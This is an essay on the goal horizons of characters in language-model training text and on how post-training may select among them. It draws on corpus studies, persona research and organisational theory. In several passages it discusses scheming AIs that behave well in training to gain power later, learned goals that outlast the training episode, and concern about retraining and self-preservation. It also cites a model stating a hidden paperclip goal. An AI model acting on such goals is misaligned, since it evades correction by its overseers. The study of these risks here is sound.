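# Goal Horizons of the Characters in Human-Written Text, and Which of Them Reward Training Amplifies

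## What a goal horizon is, and how characters get into a language model

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, from which it learns to imitate many kinds of speaker, such as clerks, presidents, heroines of novels, and robots in science fiction. Some of these characters want things much further off than others do. A clerk's business with a customer ends when the clerk stamps the form, whereas a conqueror may want to found a dynasty. A character's *goal horizon* is how far beyond the present exchange the character cares about what happens.

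Developers then train the program to answer as one character, a helpful assistant, largely by rewarding some answers over others. This training may strengthen characters with some goal horizons more than others. Researchers have measured parts of the process, such as how a model infers an author's type from a few lines of text. But no one has yet counted goal horizons across a training corpus, so we can only infer how common each kind of character is.

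### How predicting text produces characters

In the first phase of training, *pretraining*, the model receives the beginning of a document and predicts what follows, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the resulting model as a conditional probability distribution, $P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \dots w_n)$, which gives the probability of each possible next token after the tokens so far. To write, a program draws a token from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the step. A model that has only been pretrained is called a *base model*.

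Characters get into the model through this procedure, though it doesn't specify any, because text is easier to predict if one can work out who is writing it. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, demonstrated this with a deliberately small example, an imaginary encyclopedia with three types of author in equal numbers. A-authors believe one set of propositions, B-authors believe another, and a credulous type believes everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Andreas generated 10,000 articles, each with ten propositions and a single author, and trained a small network on them without authorship labels. Of the articles the network then wrote, 31% fitted an A-author, 33% a B-author and 36% only the credulous type, which is close to the mix in the data. A linear classifier applied to the network's internal state partway through an article identified the author type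 with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the internal state to its average over A-articles, the network wrote A-propositions 89% of the time. The network as a whole had no consistent beliefs, but it distinguished the types of author and could write as any of them.

Real authors write to achieve something, not just to list facts. In Andreas's fuller account, an author forms an intention from beliefs and desires and puts it into words, but a language model is trained only on the words. A goal horizon is part of the author's desires, so a model can learn it only where it affects the text.

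*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) includes a short story completed by the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic. In the story, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a vice-president's post. David has wanted the same post for months and has waited his entire career for such a chance, and he writes her a lukewarm reference. A plausible continuation depends on what David wants and how long he has wanted it.

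A *character* is a person, fictional figure, AI or type of speaker that a language model has learned to imitate from text. Most researchers call this a "persona". *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona more strictly as whatever persists across one speaker's documents, such as traits, values and style. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends still has one persona, because their values stay the same. Characters take shape early in pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that, within the first 0.22% of one model's pretraining, its internal activity already contained directions that correspond to character traits.

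A base model does not settle on one of these characters in advance. Shanahan and colleagues compare it to a player of twenty questions who never picks an object. If a user asks a chatbot to think of an object, questions it, and then regenerates its final answer, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that is equally consistent with its earlier answers. Similarly, at each point in a text, a range of characters fits what has come before, and every new line narrows that range. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) calls base models "persona mixture models" for this reason.

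### From base model to Assistant

A base model can already act as a crude assistant if the input is formatted as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, with the model filling in the assistant's lines. Marks and colleagues cite an early prompt of this kind that opened with fourteen sample conversations, all with a helpful assistant.

*Post-training*, the later training by example or by reward, makes the arrangement permanent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the classic sequence. Developers first train the base model on good demonstrations. They then collect human judgments of which of two answers to the same prompt is better, and use them to train a second network, the reward model, to score answers. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the reward model scores the language model's answers, and training shifts the language model toward answers that score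 well, with a penalty for drifting too far from the version trained on demonstrations. For mathematics and similar tasks, a program that checks the result can replace the reward model. The score from either source is the *reward signal*. *The Assistant* is the character whose replies the finished model produces in conversation.

According to the *persona selection model* (Marks et al., February 2026), a language model learns a distribution over characters in pretraining, and post-training selects and refines one region of it. Each post-training example is treated as evidence about who the Assistant is, so it shifts weight toward characters who would have given that reply and away from those who would not. On this view, we can predict what an AI assistant will do by asking what the Assistant character would do.

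In symbols, for a prompt $x$, a reply $y$ that training reinforces and a character $c$:

$$P(c \mid x, y) \propto P(y \mid x, c)\,P(c)$$

The last term is the *prior weight*, the probability that the model plays character $c$ before the training step. If two characters are equally likely to give the reply, the example doesn't change the ratio of their weights. This is Bayes' rule, which is only an approximation here. Marks and colleagues think the claim that fine-tuning only reweights what pretraining supplied is somewhat too strong for the evidence.

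*The persona selection model* does not claim that its general idea is original. It lists as forerunners Andreas and the pseudonymous writer janus in 2022, Shanahan and colleagues and Hubinger and colleagues in 2023, Byrnes in 2024, and nostalgebraist in *the void* (2025). The longer statement in the forum copy allows that post-training can teach new skills, that the Assistant may vary from one context to another, and that the Assistant may not account for everything an AI system does. On one view, the underlying network has aims of its own and the Assistant is only a mask. On the opposite view, the network is like an operating system, and any goals belong to the characters that run on it. On either view, talking about what the Assistant wants is like talking about what Hamlet wants, a comparison from Anthropic's summary for general readers, also titled *The persona selection model*.

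### Reward and the episode

An *episode* is a stretch of activity for which training computes one reward. Training directly reinforces the results of that stretch. The standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, gives plays of a game and trips through a maze as examples. An episode may be one conversation for a chatbot, and it is the complete execution of a task for a model that works as an agent. *AgentJet* (2026) points out that an agent may take many turns, use tools and change things outside itself before any reward arrives.

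The boundary of an episode is easy to get wrong. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a long report on whether AIs might behave well in training in order to gain power later, separates two meanings of "episode." The "intuitive episode" is a natural-looking unit that the developers have chosen to call an episode. The "incentivized episode" is the span of time after an action within which training actively punishes the model for ignoring consequences. Training applies no direct pressure to care about anything later. If a training run lasts from 1 January to 1 July, for instance, the incentivized episode can be much shorter than six months but cannot be longer, because consequences after 1 July cannot affect the updates.

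Carlsmith illustrates the gap with a small dilemma. Each day an agent can take one point for itself or give ten points to the next day's agent, and the developers call each day an episode. If training treats the days as separate, the agent should learn to take the point. Simple agents trained with policy gradients, a common method, do learn this. But in 2020 experiments by Krueger and colleagues, another method, Q-learning, sometimes produced agents that gave the points away almost 90% of the time, even though it was set to ignore reward on later days. So developers can't assume that what they call an episode is the incentivized episode. From here on, *episode* means the incentivized episode.

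### Plan length, patience and the self

The training process and the character each have a horizon, and the two need not match. To measure a character's horizon, we need to define where the "present exchange" ends. The exchange includes the request and all the work done to meet it. A *request-bounded goal* is complete once the current request has been met, however long that takes.

Goal horizon is different from the length of a plan, which is what engineers usually mean by a "long horizon". *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines a task's horizon as the number of successive decisions or actions it requires. It also describes "time horizon", which measures an AI agent's ability by the length of task, in the time a human would need, that the agent can complete at some fixed reliability, such as half the time. Neither quantity depends on what anyone wants once the task is done. A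 clerk may spend three years and thousands of steps on an audit and want nothing further from it when the report goes out. A gambler may want a fortune that lasts for life but have no plan beyond the next hour.

*Patience* is how little a character discounts a benefit for coming later. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, distinguish it from the time horizon, the future moment at which one judges the outcome. They write the value of an option as its reward times a weight that depends on the delay, $V = \lambda(t) \cdot r$. One of their test questions offers a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum, such as $100,000, in ten years. If the time horizon is three years, only the smaller sum can arrive in time, however patient the character is.

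Reinforcement learning has the same two settings. An agent usually maximizes a sum of future rewards in which each further step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$ between zero and one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls an agent with $\gamma$ near zero short-sighted. Whether the task ever stops is a separate setting. With $\gamma = 1$ and a task of ten steps, the agent is perfectly patient but has nothing to gain after step ten. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a task that never stops, a reward fifty steps further off counts for about half a percent of its face value, but the agent always has more to gain. A usurper who wants lasting power but cannot wait until spring is a character of this second kind.

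Characters also differ in how widely they draw their "self". A king may count his heirs as part of himself, and an AI might count its copies. Heirs and copies carry on into the future, so a wide self often comes with a long horizon, but it doesn't have to. People passing buckets at a fire may think entirely in terms of "we" and want only to put the fire out tonight. A hermit who cares about nobody else may want to live forever. In Carlsmith's dilemma, the ten points go to tomorrow's agent, so giving them out of concern for that agent shows a horizon that extends at least to tomorrow. If the points went to a copy running today on another machine, giving them could show a wide self but would leave the horizon unknown.

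### A scale with four steps

Texts seldom give dates for a character's goals, but a reader can usually tell where a goal would stop. A rough scale of horizons can be based on that.

| Step | The goal is finished when | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded by the request | the customer has what they asked for | a clerk at an enquiry desk |
| Bounded by a role or term of office | the character leaves the post | a president speaking in office |
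| Bounded by a life or project | the career, the life or the work is complete | David, in the story about the reference |
| Open-ended | never | an AI that wants paperclips |

The president comes from Marks and colleagues, who use Barack Obama's speeches as an example of text that a language model can continue only if it has some model of the speaker. The paperclip AI is a stock figure in writing about AI takeover. It has also appeared in a real model's output. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a half-sentence about not revealing its secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips. Filling an order for a thousand paperclips would be a request-bounded goal, but the AI in the stories has an *open-ended goal*, one that is never finished. Lasting power, a dynasty and a legacy are also open-ended goals.

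All four placements are judgment calls. A president in office may be thinking about the history books, and David may just want a better salary. A person can also have goals on several steps at once, so it makes sense to place a character by the furthest-reaching goal that shapes what it does in the text. The steps also don't correspond neatly to numbers of years. A cathedral that takes two centuries to build is still a project with an end, so the mason who wants to see it finished is one step below a petty tyrant who wants to rule forever.

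Where a goal stops matters more than how many years it covers, because a training episode also ends. A request-bounded character whose task fits inside the episode has nothing at stake afterwards, but one whose goal outlasts the episode may care who holds the post next year, or whether anyone retrains the model, and so has reasons to act now for the sake of what comes later. A model could learn such a goal without its developers intending it. In Carlsmith's example, developers reward a model for collecting gold coins within a ten-minute window, and the model could still learn to want as many coins as possible over all time, a goal that might score quite well inside the ten minutes. Goals confined to the episode are also less reassuring when episodes are long. Developers who want an AI to carry out long projects may well train it on very long episodes, and a character that cares about nothing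 beyond such an episode can still have a lot of time to plan.

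## Who writes the training text and who is written about

How readily a base model plays a clerk or a conqueror probably depends on how often each appears in its training text. There are at least three ways to count appearances, and each gives a different mix of characters: we can count the people who wrote the text, the people it mentions, or the people whose wants it describes.

### Three counts of one corpus

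In a corpus of 1,000 documents, invented for illustration, clerks wrote 450 notices and replies to customers, private people wrote 250 blog posts, reporters wrote 200 news articles, historians wrote 80 histories and biographies, and rulers wrote 20 speeches. In 780 documents, the person mentioned most is a customer or other private person (all the notices, replies and blog posts, plus 80 news articles). In the other 220, it is a ruler. Most of the documents don't describe anyone's aims. A ruler's aims are described in 180 (90 news articles, 70 histories and biographies, and all 20 speeches), a private person's in 120, and a clerk's in 10.

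| Invented corpus | Wrote the document | Mentioned most | Aims described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 450 | 0 | 10 |
| Private people | 250 | 780 | 120 |
| Reporters and historians | 280 | 0 | 0 |
| Rulers | 20 | 220 | 180 |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 690 |

Clerks wrote 45% of this corpus, but only 3% of the documents that describe aims describe a clerk's aims. Rulers wrote 2% of the corpus, and 58% of the documents that describe aims describe a ruler's.

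The unit of counting matters too. Pretraining predicts tokens, so a long document counts for more than a short one. If a notice has 200 words and a history or biography 100,000, the clerks' notices add up to 90,000 words and the historians' books to eight million, which puts historians far ahead of clerks as writers. (Real corpora contain a much smaller proportion of books than this one.)

We can only infer whether a model's behaviour depends more on the amount of text written by a type of person or the amount written about them. When a model writes in someone's own voice, the amount of text by similar people should matter most. To predict what a character would do next, it also needs information about what such characters want. A clerk's notices give few clues about that, whereas a biographer may spend chapters on a ruler's goals. So a model could have a lot of practice at sounding like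 a clerk but much more explicit information about how rulers think. One document can also involve two goal horizons, such as a conqueror's and that of a biographer who may only want to finish the book.

### Who writes the web

Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, searched 24 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for English-language websites with a page about the site's owner, such as "about me" or "about us". They found 10.3 million such sites and paired each owner's page with a random page from the same site. They classified 7.7 million of the owners as organisations and 2.6 million as individuals. They often could tell which from the web address, and otherwise used a classifier based on features such as the proportion of pronouns and personal names.

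A second model extracted the roles that individuals gave themselves, as in "I am a designer, entrepreneur, and mother". It found at least one role on 78% of individuals' pages, and those pages averaged 5.5 roles, so one site can count towards several occupations. The most common occupational group was arts, design, entertainment, sports and media, with 1.1 million sites, followed by production with 620,000, community and social service with 452,000, computing and mathematics with 365,000, and education and libraries with 308,000. Production includes makers, builders and mechanics, but also designers and engineers.

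Clerks may write a lot even though office work is not among these five families. They mostly write on an employer's behalf, so their words would be counted under the 7.7 million organisations, for which the method identifies no individual author.

Developers usually filter web pages before training on them, scoring each page and discarding the low scorers. Lucy and colleagues tried ten filters from earlier language models on their pages, six for "quality" and four for detecting English. Four of the quality filters were classifiers that score a page by its resemblance to a reference collection, such as Wikipedia or pages that Reddit users had linked to. For the filters that give scores, the researchers simulated two policies, one keeping only the top 10% of pages and the other removing only the bottom 10%. If occupation made no difference, the first policy would keep about 10% of the pages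 from every occupation, and the second would remove about 10%.

Pages from less prestigious occupations scored lower on all five model-based quality filters, although the relationship was small. Under the strict policy, a copy of the filter for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, kept 38% of correspondents' pages and 34% of historians'. Under the lenient policy, it removed 33% of home inspectors' pages and 23% of estate agents'. A filter based on the pages that Wikipedia cites kept 30% of mayors' pages, and one based on Wikipedia itself removed 20% of dental assistants' pages.

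Prestige is not the same as goal horizon, and the pattern has exceptions. One filter, which measures how predictable a page is to a model trained on Wikipedia, kept 30% of law clerks' pages, a larger share than for any other role. Simple rules about length, repetition and common words removed a slightly smaller share of individuals' pages (25.9%) than of organisations' (28.3%). Still, the filters may have changed whose aims the text describes as well as who wrote it. Correspondents and historians write mainly about other people, often powerful ones, so keeping more of their pages probably means keeping more descriptions of what powerful people want.

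### Newer filters

Lucy and colleagues tested filters used for GPT-3, the first LLaMA models and others of that period. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) examined two newer filters. FineWeb-Edu rates a page's educational value, and DCLM-fasttext scores text by how closely it resembles a reference collection, mostly conversations with GPT-4. The researchers sorted 200 billion tokens of cleaned Common Crawl text into 24 formats, using a small classifier trained to imitate a large language model's labels. They then looked at the formats of the roughly 30 billion tokens that each filter scored highest.

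| Share of tokens (%) | Before filtering | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 |
| Product pages | 11.5 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| News articles | 9.0 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Comment sections | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| Knowledge articles | 3.6 | 15.2 | 6.9 |
| Creative writing | 1.9 | 1.3 | 5.4 |
| Customer support | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-fasttext both cut product pages and customer support, the formats in which a writer most clearly serves a customer. They also cut news, although several older filters favoured news sites. But FineWeb-Edu quadruples the share of encyclopedia-style articles, while DCLM-fasttext nearly triples the share of creative writing, where the characters are invented. So two filters with the same stated purpose of improving quality can select text with considerably different writers and characters.

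### What goes into a corpus now

Dolma, an open corpus of English text, is a useful baseline because it dates from before developers added synthetic text in bulk. According to the breakdown in *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025), 81% of the tokens in Dolma 1.6 came from web pages, 13% from code, 3% from Reddit and 2% from academic papers. Project Gutenberg's books and Wikipedia together supplied 0.3%.

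Web text is still central in corpora documented in 2026. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) calls general web text the "backbone" of its corpus. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) divides 10.6 trillion tokens into web text and general knowledge, code, and mathematics. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) lists web text, code, books, and synthetic data in a corpus of 8.2 trillion tokens. Its developers also mixed in examples of instructions and answers before post-training.

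*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives a much fuller account. The team trained four of the models on the same 22 trillion tokens. The human-written sources include several web crawls, Wikipedia, Hacker News, Stack Exchange, old books, chat logs from the Ubuntu software community, court records, proceedings of the European Parliament, patents and scientific papers. To filter the web pages, the team scored each one with FineWeb-Edu and two other classifiers and used the highest score. About a third of the tokens in the final mix are web text, including questions, answers and rewrites that language models produced from web pages.

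About 10 trillion of the corpus's 22 trillion tokens are synthetic, meaning a language model wrote them. Most of the team's own synthetic text came from two open models, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B. These two models, each completing one request after another, probably wrote more of the corpus than anyone else. Their text also has patterns that a large group of human writers would not share. GPT-OSS ended 73% of its programming exercises with "Good luck!", which the team had to remove.

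Some of this synthetic text is chat transcripts. The team turned 32 million conversations into plain text, many with labels such as "User" and "Assistant" or "Human" and "AI". It also generated 8.1 million tutoring dialogues, in which the student who solves the problem has the assistant's role. In 5.1 million of these, the tutor has a randomly chosen profession, hobbies and location. Developers therefore choose some of the characters themselves, and a model can learn a good deal about how an assistant talks before post-training starts.

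The same corpus has 290 million synthetic documents about planning (898 billion tokens), which include timelines, risks and budgets. These could teach a model to make long plans without giving it lasting goals.

### Whose aims get described

Product pages and worked mathematics problems contain little about anyone's ambitions, so descriptions of people's aims in training text probably come mostly from biography, history, news and fiction. Biographers and historians tend to choose people whose acts had lasting effects.

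Lasting aims look more common than they are when biographers choose subjects who had a lasting effect. Suppose that 1,000 people in a population of 100,000 want to build something that will outlive them, and ten succeed. Of the 99,000 with more modest aims, another ten have a lasting effect by accident. If biographers write about all twenty, half of their subjects had a lasting aim, compared with 1% of the population. The 990 who had the same ambition and failed leave much less text behind.

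Hindsight can raise the proportion further. Biographers know how the story ends and tend to select the episodes that led there. Suppose one of the ten accidental successes was an engineer who repaired pumps because customers complained, and who one day found a better design. Each repair was a request-bounded goal, but the biography may present the early ones as the first steps of a lifelong mission to bring clean water to the poor. If biographers treat all ten this way, all twenty lives appear to have had a lasting aim. A model trained on the books learns the characters as the books present them, so it would link lasting effects with lasting intentions more closely than they were linked in the actual lives.

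Some kinds of writing are less prone to this. People write diaries, letters and forum posts without knowing how things will turn out, and some historians explain events by prices, weather and accident instead of anyone's intentions. News is a mixed case because reporters favour people whose decisions affect many others, but usually write before the outcome is known. The aims they report can also be very short-term, such as a minister's wish to win Thursday's vote. So even if most of the aims described in a real corpus belong to rulers, most of those aims may not be open-ended.

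### How far ahead the dates reach

References to future dates are an indirect measure of how far ahead people look when they write. *Extracting Collective Expectations about the Future from Large Text Collections* (Jatowt and Au Yeung, 2011) used a program to find expressions such as "next year" or "in 2020" in 3.6 million news articles from 1990 to 2010. About 2.7 million of these expressions referred to the future, 4.2 million to the present and 7 million to the past. The number of references to future dates dropped steeply at about two months after an article's publication and changed much less for later dates. The articles came from searches for 61 topics, including countries, companies and famous people, so they are not a random sample of news.

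Web pages seemed to refer to a more distant future, partly because the researchers searched for specific years, which left out phrases such as "tomorrow" and "next week". In October 2009, Jatowt, Kawai and colleagues (2010), in *Analyzing Collective View of Future, Time-referenced Events on the Web*, sent a search engine 873,054 queries built around phrases such as "in the year 2030", covering every year from 2010 to 2050. The number of results fell sharply over the first four years and levelled off around 2015, with small peaks at round years such as 2020, 2030 and 2050. Results for the nearer years were about football, the Olympics and the end of support for Windows XP, while the terms that stood out for 2030 and 2050 concerned energy, climate and population.

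*Mapping Temporal Horizons* (Jatowt, Antoine and colleagues, 2015) studied 25 million tweets in Japanese and 158 million in English from the United States. Of the tweets that mentioned a time, 40% of the Japanese ones and 58% of the American ones were about the future. These were mostly about the next day, and especially the next hour. Japanese tweets about times more than two years ahead often mentioned marriage or the 2020 Olympics, which Tokyo had just been chosen to host.

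Thorstad and Wolff (2016), in *Temporal Horizons and Decision-Making*, estimated how far into the future people's tweets refer. Among 8.55 million American tweets, they found 258,281 about the future whose distance they could estimate from a list of 58 keywords, such as "tomorrow". The average was 1.27 days. No estimate exceeded 180 days, so the method could hardly have detected a wish that would take decades to fulfil. In a second experiment, they asked people to choose between a smaller sum now and $100 after a delay of between a week and 20 years. People who tweeted about a more distant future tended to be more willing to wait, but the correlation was weak (0.20).

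A later study by the same two researchers again found horizons of only a few days, although earlier research had suggested that people look years ahead. Wolff thought the difference might come from social media itself, according to Emory Magazine's *#I See the Future*. If so, the writers of a corpus with more tweets would seem to look less far ahead, even if they were no different from other writers.

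None of these studies measured goals. A page about the world's population in 2050 may not describe anyone who wants something in 2050, and a king who wants his line to rule forever gives no date. Counting dates will therefore miss many open-ended goals, perhaps most. *Detecting Future-related Contexts of Entity Mentions* (Prashar, Shukla and Jatowt, 2025) tested whether language models can tell that a sentence concerns the future when it contains no explicit time expression, using 19,540 sentences about well-known subjects from Wikipedia. Such a classifier might catch the king's wish, but a count of goal horizons would also need to record whose wish it is and when, if ever, it would be satisfied.

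## Clerks, assistants and service roles

Clerks, librarians and helpline staff mostly write to answer requests, and when a request is finished depends on the kind of text. In a support exchange, the customer describes a fault, the agent proposes a fix, and the exchange ends when the customer says it worked or the agent closes the ticket. Such exchanges are scarce on the web, but they make up most of the Ubuntu chat logs in the K2 Team's corpus.

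On Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, the person who asked can mark one answer as accepted. The asker is then done, but the answer stays online, and votes from later readers raise its author's reputation score, so a volunteer may still care about an answer years later. The writer of a manual has to guess in advance what the reader will want to do, such as replace a filter, and the reader is finished after the last step. At a library's reference desk, the patron decides when a question has been completely answered, and the American Library Association's guidelines advise librarians to ask whether it has.

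Many servants and clerks in fiction have only a line or two. A footman announces a visitor and leaves, and the reader never learns what else he wants. A clerk who gets a large part in a novel often has it because he wants something beyond his job. Uriah Heep, the clerk in Charles Dickens's *David Copperfield* (1850), keeps saying how humble he is while he works to take over his employer's law practice. If this pattern is common, the clerks whose aims are described in a model's training text are more ambitious than the clerks whose notices and replies it learns to imitate.

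### The office and the person who holds it

The sociologist Max Weber gave the classic account of why a worker's goal in such roles can end with fulfilling the request. In *Economy and Society* (1922), he described the modern office as separate from whoever holds it. Officials follow written rules within a fixed area of responsibility, keep the office's money apart from their own, and can't sell the post or leave it to their children. They are loyal to the purpose of the office, unlike a vassal, who is loyal to a lord. In *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), Weber wrote that if a superior insists on an order despite a good official's objection, the official carries it out as if he agreed with it.

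Chester Barnard, a telephone executive, looked at the same relationship from the employee's side. In *The Functions of the Executive* (1938), he imagined ranking all the orders an employee might receive by how acceptable they are. The employee would refuse some, others are borderline, and the rest fall in a "zone of indifference", where the employee obeys without asking whether the order is good. Barnard's example is a soldier who enlisted knowing that the army regularly moves its men around a region, and so doesn't mind which town he is sent to. The zone is wide if the job's benefits far outweigh its burdens, and narrow if they barely do. Herman Melville's *Bartleby, the Scrivener* (1853) is about a copyist whose zone shrinks to nothing. He first declines to check a document and eventually declines all work.

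Herbert Simon, who renamed this range the "zone of acceptance", put it into mathematical form in *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship* (1951). In a sale, the two sides agree on one task and its price. In employment, the worker accepts a wage $w$ and lets the employer choose the task $x$ later, from an agreed range. The satisfaction of each side is

$$S_{\text{employer}} = F_1(x) - a_1 w, \qquad S_{\text{worker}} = F_2(x) + a_2 w$$

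where $F_1$ and $F_2$ measure how much each side likes having that task done, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ how much each cares about money. Employment suits both sides when $F_1$ varies a lot in ways that nobody can predict and $F_2$ hardly varies at all. A shopkeeper can't tell in March whether a Friday in June will call for stocktaking or for serving customers, and the shop assistant doesn't mind which it is.

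In Simon's model, the worker can accept one request after another without weighing them because the worker mostly wants the wage. Weber's officials also have rewards outside the task, since they receive a salary and a pension and expect to be promoted over their careers. The theory of the bounded role therefore assumes a person whose own goals extend well beyond the request.

### Ambition behind the request

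In the story of Linda and David from Marks and colleagues, David's own goal conflicts with the request. Linda asks him for a reference, a small task with a clear end. He writes one, so he has nominally done what she asked, but because he wants the job himself, he makes the letter too lukewarm to help her.

The letter alone wouldn't reveal David's ambition, because honest referees write lukewarm letters too. Readers know about it only because the narrator mentions it. Support transcripts have no narrator, and an agent who is content with the job may type the same reply as one who hopes to run the department in five years, since good service is how agents get promoted. The two would behave differently only where serving the customer conflicts with getting ahead, as it did for David. A corpus full of polite, completed exchanges is therefore weak evidence that the characters in it want nothing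 more. The story is also weak evidence that they do, because it is a single example that the researchers chose. It shows that a base model can handle a character with a hidden career goal, but not how often the model would give a clerk such a goal.

Some people's ambition is to serve. Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's *The Remains of the Day* (1989), regards his decades of work as a contribution to great affairs through the lord he served. Although each tray he carries in is a request-bounded task, his goal spans his whole life.

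Other service roles require looking far ahead. A primary-school teacher wants pupils to be able to read long after the lesson ends. A doctor who prescribes tablets for high blood pressure hopes to prevent a stroke decades later. Trustees of a university's endowment have no final date. In *What Is Permanent Endowment Income?* (1974), the economist James Tobin called them guardians of the future against the claims of the present.

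These characters care about distant events on someone else's behalf, and their duty ends when they leave the post, so they belong on the second step of the scale, where a goal is bounded by a role or term of office. A trustee can retire and stop worrying about the fund. But a trustee who expects the next one to squander the money has a reason to stay on. Concern for other people's futures can therefore make a character cling to a position, as ambition can.

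Characters who have no life outside the request are rare even in fiction. One is Mr. Meeseeks, from a 2014 episode of the cartoon *Rick and Morty*, a cheerful blue creature who appears when someone presses a button on a box, carries out one request and then vanishes. Existing is painful for a Meeseeks, so it wants to finish quickly. When a man named Jerry asks for help taking two strokes off his golf game and makes no progress, his Meeseeks summons another to help, and that one summons more. Eventually the crowd decides to kill Jerry, because he would take no strokes if he were dead. They vanish only when his swing improves. Their goal extends no further than the request, but they are still dangerous because they will do anything to complete it.

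### Which characters the Assistant resembles

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence about which of these characters the Assistant is most like. It compared the Assistant with 275 roles, such as editor, jester, oracle and hive, inside three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). The researchers gave each model five different instructions to play each role and asked it the same 240 questions under each instruction, for a total of 1,200 answers per role. Another model judged how fully each answer was in character. The researchers then averaged the role-playing model's internal activity over the in-character answers to get a vector, a list of numbers that represents the role. They made another vector from the model's ordinary answers as itself.

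The researchers then looked for the directions along which the role vectors differ most. The main direction was nearly the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92 between the roles' positions in any two of them. The Assistant was 3% of the range from one end of this direction, but at least 27% from either end of each of the next nine. So characters inside these models differ mainly in roughly how much they resemble the Assistant. For their experiments, the researchers defined the *Assistant Axis* as the Assistant's vector minus the average vector of the fully played roles, which points in much the same direction as the main one.

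| Model | Roles most like the Assistant | Roles least like the Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | generalist, witness, specialist, synthesizer, summarizer | fool, zealot, poet, hoarder, narcissist |
| Qwen 3 32B | interpreter, generalist, facilitator, collaborator, moderator | poet, leviathan, pirate, comedian, eldritch |
| Llama 3.3 70B | generalist, interpreter, synthesizer, teacher, reviewer | procrastinator, fool, hoarder, narcissist, zealot |

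These neighbours matter partly because of the affinity effect, in which the Assistant takes on traits more readily from characters that resemble it. Lu and colleagues did not measure goal horizons, so we can only judge them from the names of the roles. Most of the closest roles are jobs done for other people. Several, such as interpreter and reviewer, have goals that naturally end with the current task, though a teacher's goals extend further. The least similar roles also vary in horizon, from a zealot who may serve a cause that never ends to a procrastinator who hardly plans ahead. When the researchers repeated the analysis with 240 character traits, "patient" and "strategic" were among the traits closest to Llama's Assistant, and "impulsive" was among the furthest from Qwen's. The Assistant in these models seems closer to a professional who can think ahead than to a clerk who has no interest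 in the future.

Two experiments suggest that most of this structure comes from pretraining. In the first, Lu and colleagues ran the post-trained Gemma's answers through its base model and repeated the analysis. The main directions were nearly identical. In the second, they took the axis from post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and steered the matching base models by adding it to their internal activity. The base models then completed openings such as "My job is to", 400 times at each steering strength. Steering towards the Assistant produced more speakers who were therapists, consultants or other supportive professionals, and far fewer with a religious or spiritual purpose. Base models therefore already have a direction for helpful human professionals. Post-training seems to move the Assistant to the helpful end of that direction and add other associations, such as being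 an AI.

Steering a post-trained model away from the Assistant can make it claim a human identity when it plays a role. Asked for its name while playing a debugger, Qwen normally replied that it was Qwen, a language model. When steered, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years' experience. A steered model playing an economist said it was born in São Paulo. A character with a human biography is probably more likely to have human ambitions, though the biography alone doesn't show that it has them.

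The researchers also tracked the models' positions on the axis during simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 for each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the Assistant end during coding and writing help but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. The user's latest message predicted between 53% and 77% of the variation in a model's position, and requests for bounded tasks were among the messages that kept it near the Assistant end. In one conversation, a lonely user confided in Qwen and said they would never talk to anyone else. Qwen, by then far from its usual position, promised to be with the user "forever". When the researchers replayed the conversation while preventing the model's activity from falling too low on the axis, Qwen still offered support but encouraged the user to seek out other people. This is one conversation with a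 fairly small model, but the promise is open-ended, which answers to coding questions almost never are.

### How far ahead developers want an assistant to care

Developers also write down what they want the Assistant to be like. The *Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025), which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, compares the assistant to a conscientious employee who may push back politely but respects the user's final decision. OpenAI's announcement of an earlier edition similarly compared it to a "high-integrity human assistant".

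Unlike an employee with a career, the assistant could pursue only goals that followed from its instructions under OpenAI's 2025 rules. OpenAI specifically ruled out self-preservation, evading shutdown, and gathering money, data or computing power for their own sake. Barnard's employee obeys because the job serves some personal interest, but OpenAI wanted the assistant to obey without having one.

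The assistant was still supposed to consider the user's long-term goals. If a user was having trouble with a colleague, it could suggest ways to repair the relationship, but it must not message the colleague on its own initiative. OpenAI applied the same rule to its own mission. The assistant should consider the aim of benefiting humanity when interpreting its instructions, but should not pursue that aim unless someone told it to. For longer jobs, the assistant and user had to agree on what it could do, and every agreement needed a shutdown timer. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London from 15 to 18 March, and the assistant proposes a budget of $4,000 and promises to finish booking within 24 hours. The trip ends on 18 March, but the assistant's goal is complete once it has made the bookings.

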